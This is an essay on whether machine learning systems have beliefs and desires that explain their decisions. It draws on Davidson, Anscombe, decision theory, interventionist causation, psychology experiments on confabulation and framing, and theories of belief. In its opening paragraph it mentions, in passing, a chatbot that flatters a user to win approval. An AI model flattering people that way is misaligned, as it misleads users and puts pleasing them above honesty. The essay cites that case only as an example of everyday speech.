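# Do automated systems have beliefs and desires that explain their decisions?

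## What is it to explain a decision by beliefs and desires?

A reason explanation accounts for what someone did by citing the beliefs and desires they acted on. This is the ordinary way of explaining human conduct, and philosophers have argued for decades about how it works. People now explain the behavior of machines in the same way, saying that a credit model refused an applicant because it considered her a bad risk, or that a chatbot flattered a user because it wanted approval. Such sentences might be literally true of machine learning systems, or they might be just a convenient way of speaking. Deciding which requires knowing what a person who gives a reason explanation is committed to.

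Suppose a man tells a colleague that he cycles to work because he wants to lose weight. His answer names a desire, which is a state that disposes its holder to bring something about. The explanation also depends on a belief he leaves unspoken, that cycling will help him lose weight. A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and guides action accordingly. If he thought cycling wouldn't help, his desire to lose weight would give him no reason to cycle. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett bases such explanations on the idea that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. These definitions of belief and desire are provisional, as it is disputed what a state must do to count as either.

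The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action whether or not anyone acts on them, from motivating reasons, the considerations for which an agent in fact acted, good or bad. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because, as he thinks, she has been unfaithful. Her infidelity is his motivating reason, although it never happened, and it gives him no normative reason to kill her. The fact that he believed she was unfaithful explains the killing, and this fact is distinct from both kinds of reason. Belief-desire explanations cite the state of mind, while the motivating reason is what that state is about.

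### Davidson's causal account

Most philosophers start from "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 essay by the philosopher Donald Davidson that opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson says that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind. He calls this pair the primary reason. Pro attitudes include moral principles, social conventions, lifelong goals and passing fancies, and they need not involve any judgement that the action is worth doing. A man might have an urge all his life to drink a can of paint, and finally give in to it, without ever thinking it was a good idea.

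A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that somebody is home. These are four descriptions of one action. His wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler.

A reason makes an action intelligible by showing what the agent saw in it, but Davidson argues that the agent acts for that reason only if the belief and desire also cause the action. This claim made the essay famous. Suppose the cyclist wants to lose weight and thinks cycling will help, but he cycled only because his car was at the garage. He had a reason to cycle, but he did not cycle for that reason. Davidson's explanation is that the belief and desire did not cause him to cycle.

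Davidson's argument that reasons are causes is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, as Kietzmann (2022) points out in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*. Davidson challenges anyone who denies that reasons are causes to find another way to distinguish the reasons a person merely has from the reasons the person acts on.

Most of the essay answers objections, since the prevailing opinion in 1963 was against Davidson. Some critics held that beliefs and desires are standing states and that only events can be causes. Davidson replied that a bridge may collapse because of a structural defect, which is also a standing state, and that an event is usually among the causes of an action anyway, as when a driver notices his turn coming up and signals. Others held that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to turn on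 the light and turning it on are connected in meaning. He replied that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal connections hold between the things described. For example, a fire can have a cause even though "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone.

The objection from laws, which matters more for what follows, is that causes must fall under laws, and no strict law connects beliefs and desires to actions. Davidson agrees that there is no such law. But someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without having a law that predicts which blows break which windows. The law that covers the case, if anyone ever states it, will use concepts quite different from "rock" and "window". Similarly, the laws behind human action might be neurological or chemical. If that is right, a reason explanation can be true and causal without an exact science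 of beliefs.

An acknowledged problem for the account is that a belief and a desire can cause the behaviour they support without being the reason for it. For example, a dinner guest might want a tedious speech to stop and think that dropping his glass would stop it. If this thought unnerves him so much that the glass slips from his hand, his belief and desire have caused the drop, but he did not drop the glass on purpose, let alone for a reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Defenders of Davidson's view, known as causalists, respond that the reason must cause the action "in the right way", but they have not agreed on what the right way is. Such cases show that causation is not sufficient for acting on a reason. They leave open whether it is necessary, and the cyclist argument requires only that it is necessary.

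### Reasons that make sense of an action without causing it

One of Davidson's targets was the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this sense from two others with three exchanges. Someone says that the cafeteria is serving french fries and, when asked "Why?", replies that the sign said so, which is evidence. Someone reports that the lights went out and, when asked "Why?", replies that a fuse blew, which is a cause. Someone remarks that a lecturer suddenly left the room and, when asked "Why?", replies that he needed more coffee, which is a reason for acting.

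Anscombe accepted that there are mental causes, and "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" cites one, but she claimed that motives explain actions differently. To say that a man did something out of love of truth is to interpret his action in a way that makes sense of it from his point of view. In her best-known example, a man moving the handle of a pump is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, replenishing the supply of a house and poisoning the people inside. Each "Why?" is answered by the next description in that order, and none of the answers cites an earlier event in his head that set the arm going. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, reads her as holding that a reason is a constituent of the action and therefore not its cause, since a cause would have to be separable from the action.

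Davidson accepted most of this. He agreed that reasons redescribe actions and fit them into a pattern, but said that causes do too. Calling an injury a burn, for example, redescribes it by its cause. Appealing to patterns does not identify which pattern distinguishes the cyclist who rides to lose weight from the one who rides because his car is at the garage.

Later non-causalists have tried to say what makes a reason the operative one, the reason for which the agent acted. Kietzmann finds two answers in the older literature. The first, which he draws from Anscombe, is that the operative reason is the one that figures in the agent's practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of what they are doing and why without observing themselves. The second, from the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, is that the operative reason is the one that agrees with the agent's own understanding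 of the action and best fits the agent's character and biography. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, concedes that non-causalists must connect reasons with what the agent actually does as well as with what the agent ought to do, and offers a structural account of that connection. Scott Sehon treats explanation by goals as a basic kind and argues, according to *Free Will and Action Explanation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that attempts to reduce it to causal explanation fail.

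The answer from practical knowledge has trouble explaining how people can be wrong about their own reasons. Davidson describes a man who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and who may be wrong about which motive moved him. If he can be wrong, something other than his own conviction settles which motive it was. Von Wright's answer does better here, because it allows the facts of a man's life to override what he says his reason was. But two reasons for cycling can fit a man's life equally well even when he cycles for only one of them. The obvious test is whether he still cycles once his car is back from the garage.

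That test is about what he would have done if things had been different, so it doesn't depend on settling the dispute over causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons makes the same point with Othello, who would not have killed Desdemona if he had not believed her unfaithful or had not cared about his reputation. Bennett takes no position on whether such explanations are causal, but he still asks that they support predictions. He imagines a man called Joe who hates some forty cities, each for a different reason. They are all and only the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. The generalization about Joe and ward systems is true, but it explains none of his hatreds and gives no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he comes across. Belief-desire explanations are worth having because they do support predictions about new cases.

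### A loan officer's decision

How much a reason explanation implies about other cases depends on how the beliefs and desires combine. Davidson noted that what looks afterwards like *the* reason was usually, at the time, one consideration among several, and that any serious theory for predicting actions must weigh them against each other. Decision theory does the weighing with numbers. It represents beliefs as probabilities and desires as utilities, a utility being a measure of how much an outcome matters to the agent. The expected utility of an option *a* is the sum, over every way *s* the world might turn out, of the probability of *s* times the utility of taking *a* in *s*:

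EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

An agent who fits the theory picks the option with the highest total.

Consider a loan officer with one applicant in front of her. If she lends and the applicant repays, she gains 10. If she lends and he defaults, she loses 40. Refusing is worth 0. Write *p* for the probability of repayment as she judges it, *G* for the gain and *L* for the loss. Then:

EU(lend) = *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

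She lends when this is above zero, and rearranging gives the threshold that her belief has to clear:

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*) = 40 / 50 = 80%

She thinks repayment is 75% likely, so lending has an expected utility of 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, and she refuses. The formula also determines what she would have done if her beliefs or desires had been different.

| Her belief in repayment | How much a default matters to her | Expected utility of lending | Decision |
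|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40 | −2.5 | refuse |
| 79% | 40 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 85% | 40 | +2.5 | lend |
| 75% | 20 | +2.5 | lend |

The top row shows what happened. If she had believed that repayment was 85% likely, she would have lent. If the loss had mattered to her only as 20, the threshold would have dropped to 20/30, about 67%, and she would have lent at her actual belief of 75%. A belief of 79% would have changed nothing. "She refused because she thought he might well not repay, and she minded losing the money" summarizes the whole table. Real loan officers do not work through the formula, and how closely human choices follow anything like it is a separate question. The example is useful because each counterfactual in it has a definite answer.

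The 10 and the 40 represent how much the outcomes matter to her, and they need not match the bank's accounts. If she were a week from retirement, she might care half as much about the same loss to the bank.

### Interventions

Counterfactuals of this kind are easy to get wrong. Low air pressure makes a barometer's needle fall and also brings a storm. In one sense, it is fair to say that there would have been no storm if the needle had stayed up, because a steady needle would have been a sign of steady pressure. But holding the needle up by hand would not have prevented the storm, because the needle does not affect the weather.

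The philosopher James Woodward has built a theory of causation on the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains its guiding idea, which is that if *X* causes *Y*, then intervening on *X* is a way of changing *Y*. An intervention changes one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the system to respond. Woodward gives four conditions that an intervention *I* on *X* with respect to *Y* must meet. In the loan case, *X* is the officer's belief about repayment and *Y* is her decision.

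- *I* alone fixes *X*, so that the usual causes of *X* no longer have any influence on it.
- *I* does not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*. A colleague who raises the officer's estimate by remarking that the manager plays golf with the applicant breaks this condition, since the remark could sway her decision directly.
- *I* does not itself result from something that affects *Y* by another route. If colleagues talk applicants up only in months when the branch is short of its lending target, the shortage may be what moves her.
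- *I* leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were, apart from those that lie on the path from *I* through *X* to *Y*. The officer must go on minding a default exactly as much as before.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a low barometer needle from forcing the needle down. P(storm | needle low) is the probability of a storm given that someone observes a low needle, and it is high. P(storm | do(needle low)) is the probability of a storm given that someone has forced the needle down, and it equals the ordinary probability of a storm.

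A causal claim has to support a claim about what would have happened had the cause been different, because this distinguishes a cause from something that merely accompanies the effect. Two sets of equations can fit every recorded correlation but imply different results if someone intervened to change a variable. On Woodward's view, the set that correctly predicts the results of interventions describes the causes. Davidson was already committed to a similar view, since he thought that every causal claim rests on a law and that causal laws characteristically support counterfactuals.

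Causal effects in this sense depend on background conditions. Raising the officer's belief from 75% to 85% changes her decision if she gives a default a weight of 40, but not if she gives it a weight of 20, because then she is already lending at 75%. So whether her belief makes a difference depends on her desire, and vice versa. A back-up cause can also hide the effect of her belief. Suppose the bank forbids loans to anyone under 21, and the applicant is 20. She would then refuse him even at 85%, so to find out whether her belief affects her decisions, one must look at cases where the age rule doesn't apply.

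The definition of an intervention uses causal notions throughout, so it cannot explain causation to someone who has no grasp of it, but it does turn "her belief caused the refusal" into a claim that one could in principle test. This makes Davidson's position considerably easier to accept, since a cause in Woodward's sense need not pass any energy to its effect. A gardener's failure to water a plant, for example, can be a cause of its death. The part of Anscombe's objection that remains concerns separability. An intervention needs two distinct things, one to change and one to observe. If a reason is a constituent of the action it explains, one cannot change the reason and then observe what happens to the action.

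### Input counterfactuals and state counterfactuals

The officer's refusal supports two kinds of "what if". An input counterfactual states how the decision would have differed if the decision-maker had been given different facts. Suppose the applicant's file shows an income of 30,000, and the officer would have approved the same file with an income of 45,000. A state counterfactual states how the decision would have differed if the decision-maker's own belief or desire had been different, as in "She would have lent if she had believed that repayment was 85% likely".

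The two usually go together, because a better file normally produces a more hopeful belief, but one can hold without the other. Suppose the officer has a colleague who forms no opinion about anybody's chances of repaying. He follows a printed card with rules about income, debts and missed payments, and these rules lead him to the same decision the officer would reach on every possible file. Every input counterfactual true of her is then true of him. Now suppose that, with the file unchanged, each of them somehow came to believe that this applicant was 85% likely to repay. The officer would lend, but her colleague would still follow the card and refuse.

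So a complete list of input counterfactuals, covering every possible file, would not reveal which of the two was acting on a belief about repayment. This limit is even clearer for desires, because nothing in the applicant's file corresponds to how much a default matters to the officer, and so no change to the file is a change in that desire. Changing the file is not an intervention on her belief either, because it could affect her decision in other ways. A higher income might raise her estimate of the chance of repayment, but it might also influence her decision directly if she favors wealthy applicants.

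The two kinds of statement are also useful to different people. An applicant who learns that an income of 45,000 would have got him the loan knows what to aim for, but he does not yet know why she turned him down. Only the second kind explains that she refused *because she thought* he would probably struggle to repay, and it is this kind that may not apply to machines. We can find input counterfactuals for nearly any automated decision by changing the input and running the system again, but state counterfactuals require the system to have a belief or desire that could have been different.

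### Scoring systems and language models

Two families of machine learning system are at issue. A scoring system turns facts about a case into a score or a class, such as the risk that a borrower will default or that a prisoner will reoffend. In the simplest common design the system multiplies each fact, expressed as a number, by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

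score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*))

The *x*s are the facts about the applicant, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. A lender chooses a cut-off, say 0.8, and declines everyone who scores below it.

The weights come from training rather than being written by hand. A computer runs the system on many past cases with known outcomes, measures how far its scores are from those outcomes, and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. More elaborate scoring systems use neural networks, which stack many such weighted sums in layers, with a simple non-linear step after each. The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next.

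A language model is a large neural network trained to continue text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training on a vast body of writing gives the network its general abilities. Developers then usually train it further, rewarding some kinds of answer over others, so that it acts as an assistant. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before the answer.

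A network contains two kinds of number that are easy to confuse, weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which then stay the same from one user's question to the next. The activations are temporary values that the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with the input. If a language model has anything like a standing opinion that Paris is in France, the weights must somehow store it. Anything like a judgement about the applicant whose file it is reading must show up in the activations.

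A researcher can also stop a network partway through its computation, overwrite some of its activations with other values, and let the remaining layers produce an output. No one can do this to a loan officer. The procedure appears to be exactly what a state counterfactual describes. But it counts as an intervention on a belief only if the researcher has first found activations that qualify as that belief, and if overwriting them changes the belief and nothing else that affects the output.

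## How well does this kind of explanation work for people?

To study how well reasons explain people's decisions, psychologists change what people see, read or hear, record what they choose, and ask them why. These methods are cruder than overwriting a belief and watching what happens next, which nobody can do to a loan officer. Readers have drawn three conclusions from the most famous of these experiments: that people misreport their reasons, that their preferences are unstable, and that they have no beliefs or desires that cause their actions. Only the third would undermine the explanation of the loan officer's refusal, because someone can act on a belief and misreport it afterwards, or act on a desire that a differently worded question would have changed. Anyone who thinks machines and people should meet the same standard of explanation also needs to know how well people meet it.

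### Misreported reasons

The best-known evidence that people misreport the reasons for their choices comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 people which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly. In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Memorizing related pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon" for the detergent "Tide", doubled the rate of the associated answers from 10% to 20% on average. When asked why they had said Tide, students replied that it was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

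Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by observing the process that produced it. If this is right, an outsider should identify the influences on a choice as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counselor. They varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers rated the applicant and said how each fact had influenced their ratings, while observers who never saw the file guessed how such facts would influence someone. In the table, a correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

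| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and actual influences | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The readers agreed with the observers whether or not the readers were right. They were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to count, and even there the observers were slightly more accurate, at .98. But these figures compare group averages over only five facts, so they can't show whether individual readers knew what had influenced them.

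The stockings study has a more basic problem. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suggest that shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. With identical pairs, that rule leads to the right-most one. If they did this, a shopper who says she chose it for its quality is correct, because she believed it was at least as good as the others and acted on that belief. She just doesn't know that the order in which she looked helped produce the belief. Nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs this way, so the rule is a conjecture, but it fits the data. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Similarly, Othello knows which belief he is acting on but is wrong about how he came to hold it.

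Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own evaluations, emotions and plans better than observers do. They denied that people have direct access to how these arise and take effect. Their strict test for such access was whether a person's report is more accurate than an observer's guess.

People can report fairly accurately how much weight they give to different factors when they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between rental homes or between films that varied on nine attributes. The researchers inferred from the choices how much weight each person gave to each attribute, and compared this with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of someone's choices,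 and who earned a bonus for accuracy, were less accurate than the person who made them, with correlations lower by .17 for homes and .25 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of only .44 for homes.

These weights measure how much size or location matters to someone, like the 10 and 40 in the loan officer's calculation. So people can often report what they wanted from a choice, at least in a controlled setting. Morris and colleagues had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and about half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Leaving out the people who used only one attribute lowered the averages only slightly, to .75 and .82 for homes and .52 for films. Participants knew less about how they had combined the weights. Only 35% to 47% correctly identified their method, such as adding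 everything up or looking only at the most important attribute, although guessing would have been right about one time in six.

### Swapped faces

A Swedish experiment produced a more dramatic kind of misreport. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person made 15 choices. In three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of 354 such trials, and either immediately or later in no more than 26%. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

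Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave for choosing faces they had actually picked and those they gave for substituted faces. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, so those features cannot have been the reasons for their choice. Others mentioned something true only of the face they had originally picked, such as her smile, so they retained some trace of their original choice.

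Researchers now dispute whether people fail to notice the swaps. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two computerized versions of the experiment, with 64 participants in total, that measured pupil size because pupils widen with surprise. Participants' pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they mentioned it, and many later identified swaps they had let pass. The paper attributes their silence to social or other reluctance. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable, which supports that explanation. Still, a widened pupil doesn't prove that the person knew what was wrong. If participants did know, the swaps don't show a failure of self-knowledge, but the participants were inventing reasons out of politeness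 or indifference, which makes their stated reasons even less trustworthy.

Choice blindness is therefore good evidence that people misreport their reasons, but not that desires don't cause choices, because the participant pointed at a face before the experimenter swapped it. The experiment assumes that pointing expressed a preference, since otherwise the swapped photograph would not be a mismatch. The evidence that preferences are unstable comes mainly from what happens afterwards. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) led people to reject outcomes they wanted because they had reached them by the wrong movement, and this mistaken rejection changed their later preferences. *People confabulate with high confidence* reports that researchers have also extended choice blindness to economic, political and moral choices, so the effect is not limited to choices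 between faces.

### Equivalent options, opposite choices

The strongest evidence that people's preferences are unstable comes from their choices rather than their self-reports. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 chose between a program under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The options are the same in both versions, but 72% chose the certain outcome when the options were described as lives saved and only 22% when they were described as deaths.

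In the notation used for the loan officer:

EU(certain) = *U*(200 alive)

EU(gamble) = ⅓ × *U*(600 alive) + ⅔ × *U*(0 alive)

Neither expression includes the wording. An agent who assigns fixed utilities to these outcomes and understands both versions the same way will prefer the same program each time. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

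The effect has replicated well. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants and found the effect again, at about half the original size. Researchers disagree about what it means. David Mandel argued in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and the effect vanished in his experiments when the wording made the numbers exact. Chick, Reyna and Corbin, in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016), removed ambiguities from the wording and still found the effect. Mandel's account is that the wording changes what people believe about the options and their choices fit those beliefs, while Tversky and Kahneman's is that the wording changes how much the outcomes matter to them.

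Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with their prospect theory. It holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. A simplified version gives a gain of *x* lives the value √*x* and a loss of *x* lives the value −√*x*. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, against 8.2 for the gamble. When the same outcomes count as losses, the certain deaths are worth −20 and the gamble −16.3, so the gamble is the better option. Framing effects count against fixed preferences, but their leading explanation is still a belief-desire theory because it cites what people expect and how much they care about it.

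### Is belief-desire psychology a failed theory?

The claim that people have no beliefs or desires rests on a philosophical argument rather than on these experiments. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Paul Churchland argued that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is an empirical theory, which philosophers call folk psychology, and that like any theory it could be false. One of its laws is that people who want something and think an action will get it tend to take that action. Churchland judged folk psychology by the same standards as any other theory and thought it did badly in three respects.

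- It leaves a great deal unexplained, including sleep, learning, mental illness, and how someone catches a ball on the run.
- It has hardly developed since the ancient Greeks. Its territory has even shrunk, because people once explained winds and seas by their moods as well.
- It does not fit with neuroscience and the other sciences of human beings, which fit together increasingly well.

Theories with such records have turned out to describe things that do not exist. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, but later concluded that there was no such substance. Churchland expected a mature neuroscience to show that beliefs and desires do not exist either, a position known as eliminativism.

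Jerry Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that folk psychology works so well that people overlook it. Suppose someone telephones a stranger thousands of miles away and invites him to give a lecture, and he says he will be on the three o'clock flight on Tuesday. The caller can now predict where he will be several days later, and she is usually right. If he isn't there, a problem with the airline is a more likely explanation than a flaw in folk psychology. No one could make that prediction from the physics or neuroscience of his body. Fodor accepted that folk psychology's generalizations have exceptions, but so do those of geology, and nobody doubts that rivers exist because of them.

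Fodor's reply is strong, but predictive success does not guarantee that a theory's objects are real. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses with a system of circles that do not exist. Success does show that any replacement would have to preserve most of the same predictions, including the prediction that a lecturer who thought the talk was on Wednesday would have flown in on Wednesday. Churchland's complaints about scope are weaker. In *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay* (1985), Terence Horgan and James Woodward, whose account of intervention the loan example used, pointed out that a theory of why people act needn't explain why they sleep. They also denied that folk psychology has failed to develop, since people now readily appeal to unconscious beliefs and motives. The complaint about neuroscience remains open, because psychologists and neuroscientists have yet to show in detail how beliefs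 relate to the brain. It is a reason to expect revision, perhaps large revision, but it is far from showing that nobody has ever acted on a belief. A separate argument for eliminativism, based on how neural networks store information, bears more directly on machines.

### Which state counterfactuals hold for people?

If folk psychology is only a good approximation, it is best compared to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law is not exactly true of any real gas, and it fails badly when a gas is about to turn into liquid. Engineers still use it to predict what would happen if they heated a tank, because an approximation supports counterfactuals within the range where it works.

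The best support for explaining people's decisions by their beliefs comes from experiments that correct their mistakes. Robert Jensen, in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010), found that boys in the Dominican Republic greatly underestimated how much more they would earn if they finished secondary school. He gave boys at randomly chosen schools the true figures. Their estimates rose, and over the next four years they completed between 0.20 and 0.35 more years of school on average than boys at the other schools. The actual rewards of schooling were the same for both groups, so the difference lay in what the boys believed. The information had little effect on the poorest boys, who may have been unable to afford more school whatever they thought it was worth. This is what we would expect if beliefs affect action only in combination with other causes. Hearing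 the figures might also have encouraged the boys in some other way, so the change in their beliefs may not explain the whole effect.

Desires are harder to change from outside, but appetite is an exception. Valentin, Dickinson and O'Doherty (2007), in *Determining the Neural Substrates of Goal-Directed Learning in the Human Brain*, taught people which choices on a screen would bring them different drinks, such as chocolate milk or tomato juice. They then gave each person one of the drinks until they wanted no more of it. When people were tested without receiving either drink, they made the choice associated with that drink less often. General fullness would have reduced both kinds of choice equally, and the test could not have taught them that the drink had become less pleasant, since they didn't receive it. The natural explanation is that they knew which choice led to the drink and no longer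 wanted it.

Coarse statements of this kind are well supported for people. For example, someone who thought schooling paid more would stay in school longer, and someone who had drunk enough chocolate milk would stop choosing it. The evidence doesn't support more precise statements. It is reasonable to say that a real loan officer would have lent if she had been confident that the applicant would repay, but the claim that her decision would flip at exactly 80% is an artifact of the formula. The evidence is also poor when the options are nearly equal, when a change of wording would alter the choice, or when we have only the person's own account of what influenced her. People misreport their reasons and answer differently when a question is rephrased, so the same behavior in a machine doesn't show that it lacks beliefs and desires.

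## What must a state do to count as a belief or a desire?

Searching a machine for beliefs requires some idea of what would count as finding one. The provisional definitions of belief and desire leave open whether something inside the machine must represent the world or whether the machine need only behave as though it had a view of the world. Philosophers have four main theories about this, and a machine could meet the requirements of one theory but not another. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the current disputes over language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

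Any theory also has to distinguish beliefs from desires, which can have the same content. Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while someone follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If the follower writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record because they ought to change when they don't match the world, while desires are like the shopping list because they move their holder to change the world to match them.

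### Inner representations and causal roles

Representationalism takes the comparison with written lists almost literally. In *Psychosemantics*, the book in which he defended folk psychology, Fodor held that for each attitude, such as believing or wanting, there is a relation *R* such that:

*S* has the attitude towards *P* if and only if *S* bears *R* to an inner representation that means *P*

Whether a representation is a belief or a desire depends on how the system uses it. A representation of the applicant repaying is a belief if the loan officer's mind uses it as a premise, and a desire if it uses it as a goal. Fodor added that thinking is a causal sequence of such representations, so beliefs and desires produce a decision by interacting inside the head.

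To have a belief, a machine would need activations that mean something like "this applicant will default", and its later computations would have to use them as a premise. Predictable behavior is not enough, as an example from Daniel Dennett shows. A programmer says that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is a good guide to how the program plays, but nothing stored in the program represents that thought, and the habit is a side effect of rules about other matters. Fodor replied that if the program doesn't represent the thought, the thought doesn't cause its moves.

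Representationalism would therefore support state counterfactuals in the fullest sense. If the officer's representation of a default were replaced with one of repayment, she would lend. But people seem to believe many things they have never represented, such as that elephants don't wear pajamas. Fodor limited his claim to the beliefs that take part in thinking. With that limit, the theory doesn't cover everything we call belief, but it does cover the beliefs we cite in reason explanations.

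David Lewis, a functionalist, asked for less. In "Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications" (1972), he proposed collecting everything that people take for granted about the mind, such as that seeing rain makes people believe it is raining, and that people who believe this and want to stay dry tend to take umbrellas. Call the whole collection *T*, and let *O* stand for the observable things it mentions, such as rain and umbrellas. Putting variables in place of the words for mental states gives:

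there are states *x*, *y*, … such that *T*(*x*, *y*, …, *O*)

If *x* replaced "the belief that it is raining", that belief is whichever state has the causes and effects that *T* assigns to *x*. Lewis compared this to a detective who describes a murder by three conspirators, X, Y and Z. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard turn out to have done what the detective described, they are X, Y and Z. Brain states fill the roles in people, and activations could fill them in a machine, provided that evidence changed the activations in roughly the right way and that they combined with one another to produce output.

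Since *T* describes causes and effects, any state that fits *T* supports state counterfactuals by definition. But Lewis did not require a separate representation for each belief. He thought a mind might store its beliefs the way a map stores information, where no single mark represents the fact that Leeds is north of London. An engineer might then be unable to change one belief without changing others.

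Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, mentions a common doubt about functionalism. If a team of tiny people inside a robot's head passed messages in a way that mirrored the organization of a human mind, the robot would still seem to have no mind. The example is more persuasive about feelings than about beliefs. If the team kept track of the rain and the robot took an umbrella as a result, it is hard to say what else believing that it was raining would involve. Vagueness is a bigger problem. Lewis let a state count as a belief if it fitted *T* nearly enough, and nobody has said how near a machine has to come.

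### Dispositions and interpretation

Dispositionalists identify a belief with what its holder is inclined to do. Simple versions of this idea fail because no mental state leads to particular behavior on its own. In an example that Block repeats, a man who wants an ice cream cone will grasp the one in front of him only if he doesn't think it is a tube of axle grease.

Eric Schwitzgebel avoids this problem in "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002) by including mental dispositions. On his account, to believe that *P* is to match, closely enough and in the respects that matter, the pattern of dispositions that people associate with believing *P*. The pattern covers behavior, experience and thought. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go to the fridge if she wants a beer, feel surprised to find none, and conclude that she needn't buy any. A desire is a similar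 pattern, which includes a tendency to pursue something and to enjoy the prospect of getting it.

This theory handles mixed cases well. Schwitzgebel describes a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a black student says something clever. She matches part of the pattern, and he sees no need for a further fact about whether she really believes it. A language model whose answers vary with the wording of the question might also match only part of the pattern. If the model has no experiences, it cannot match the whole pattern, and we must judge whether the rest is close enough.

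Dispositionalists disagree about whether a disposition is a cause. Gilbert Ryle, whom Block cites, held that a glass's brittleness is just the fact that it breaks easily, and does not cause it to break. On his view, saying that the officer refused because she expected a default means only that refusing was typical of someone with her dispositions. Other dispositionalists identify brittleness with the structure that makes the glass break, and the officer's belief with whatever underlies her tendencies. They can promise state counterfactuals about an inner cause, but only by adopting a view close to functionalism.

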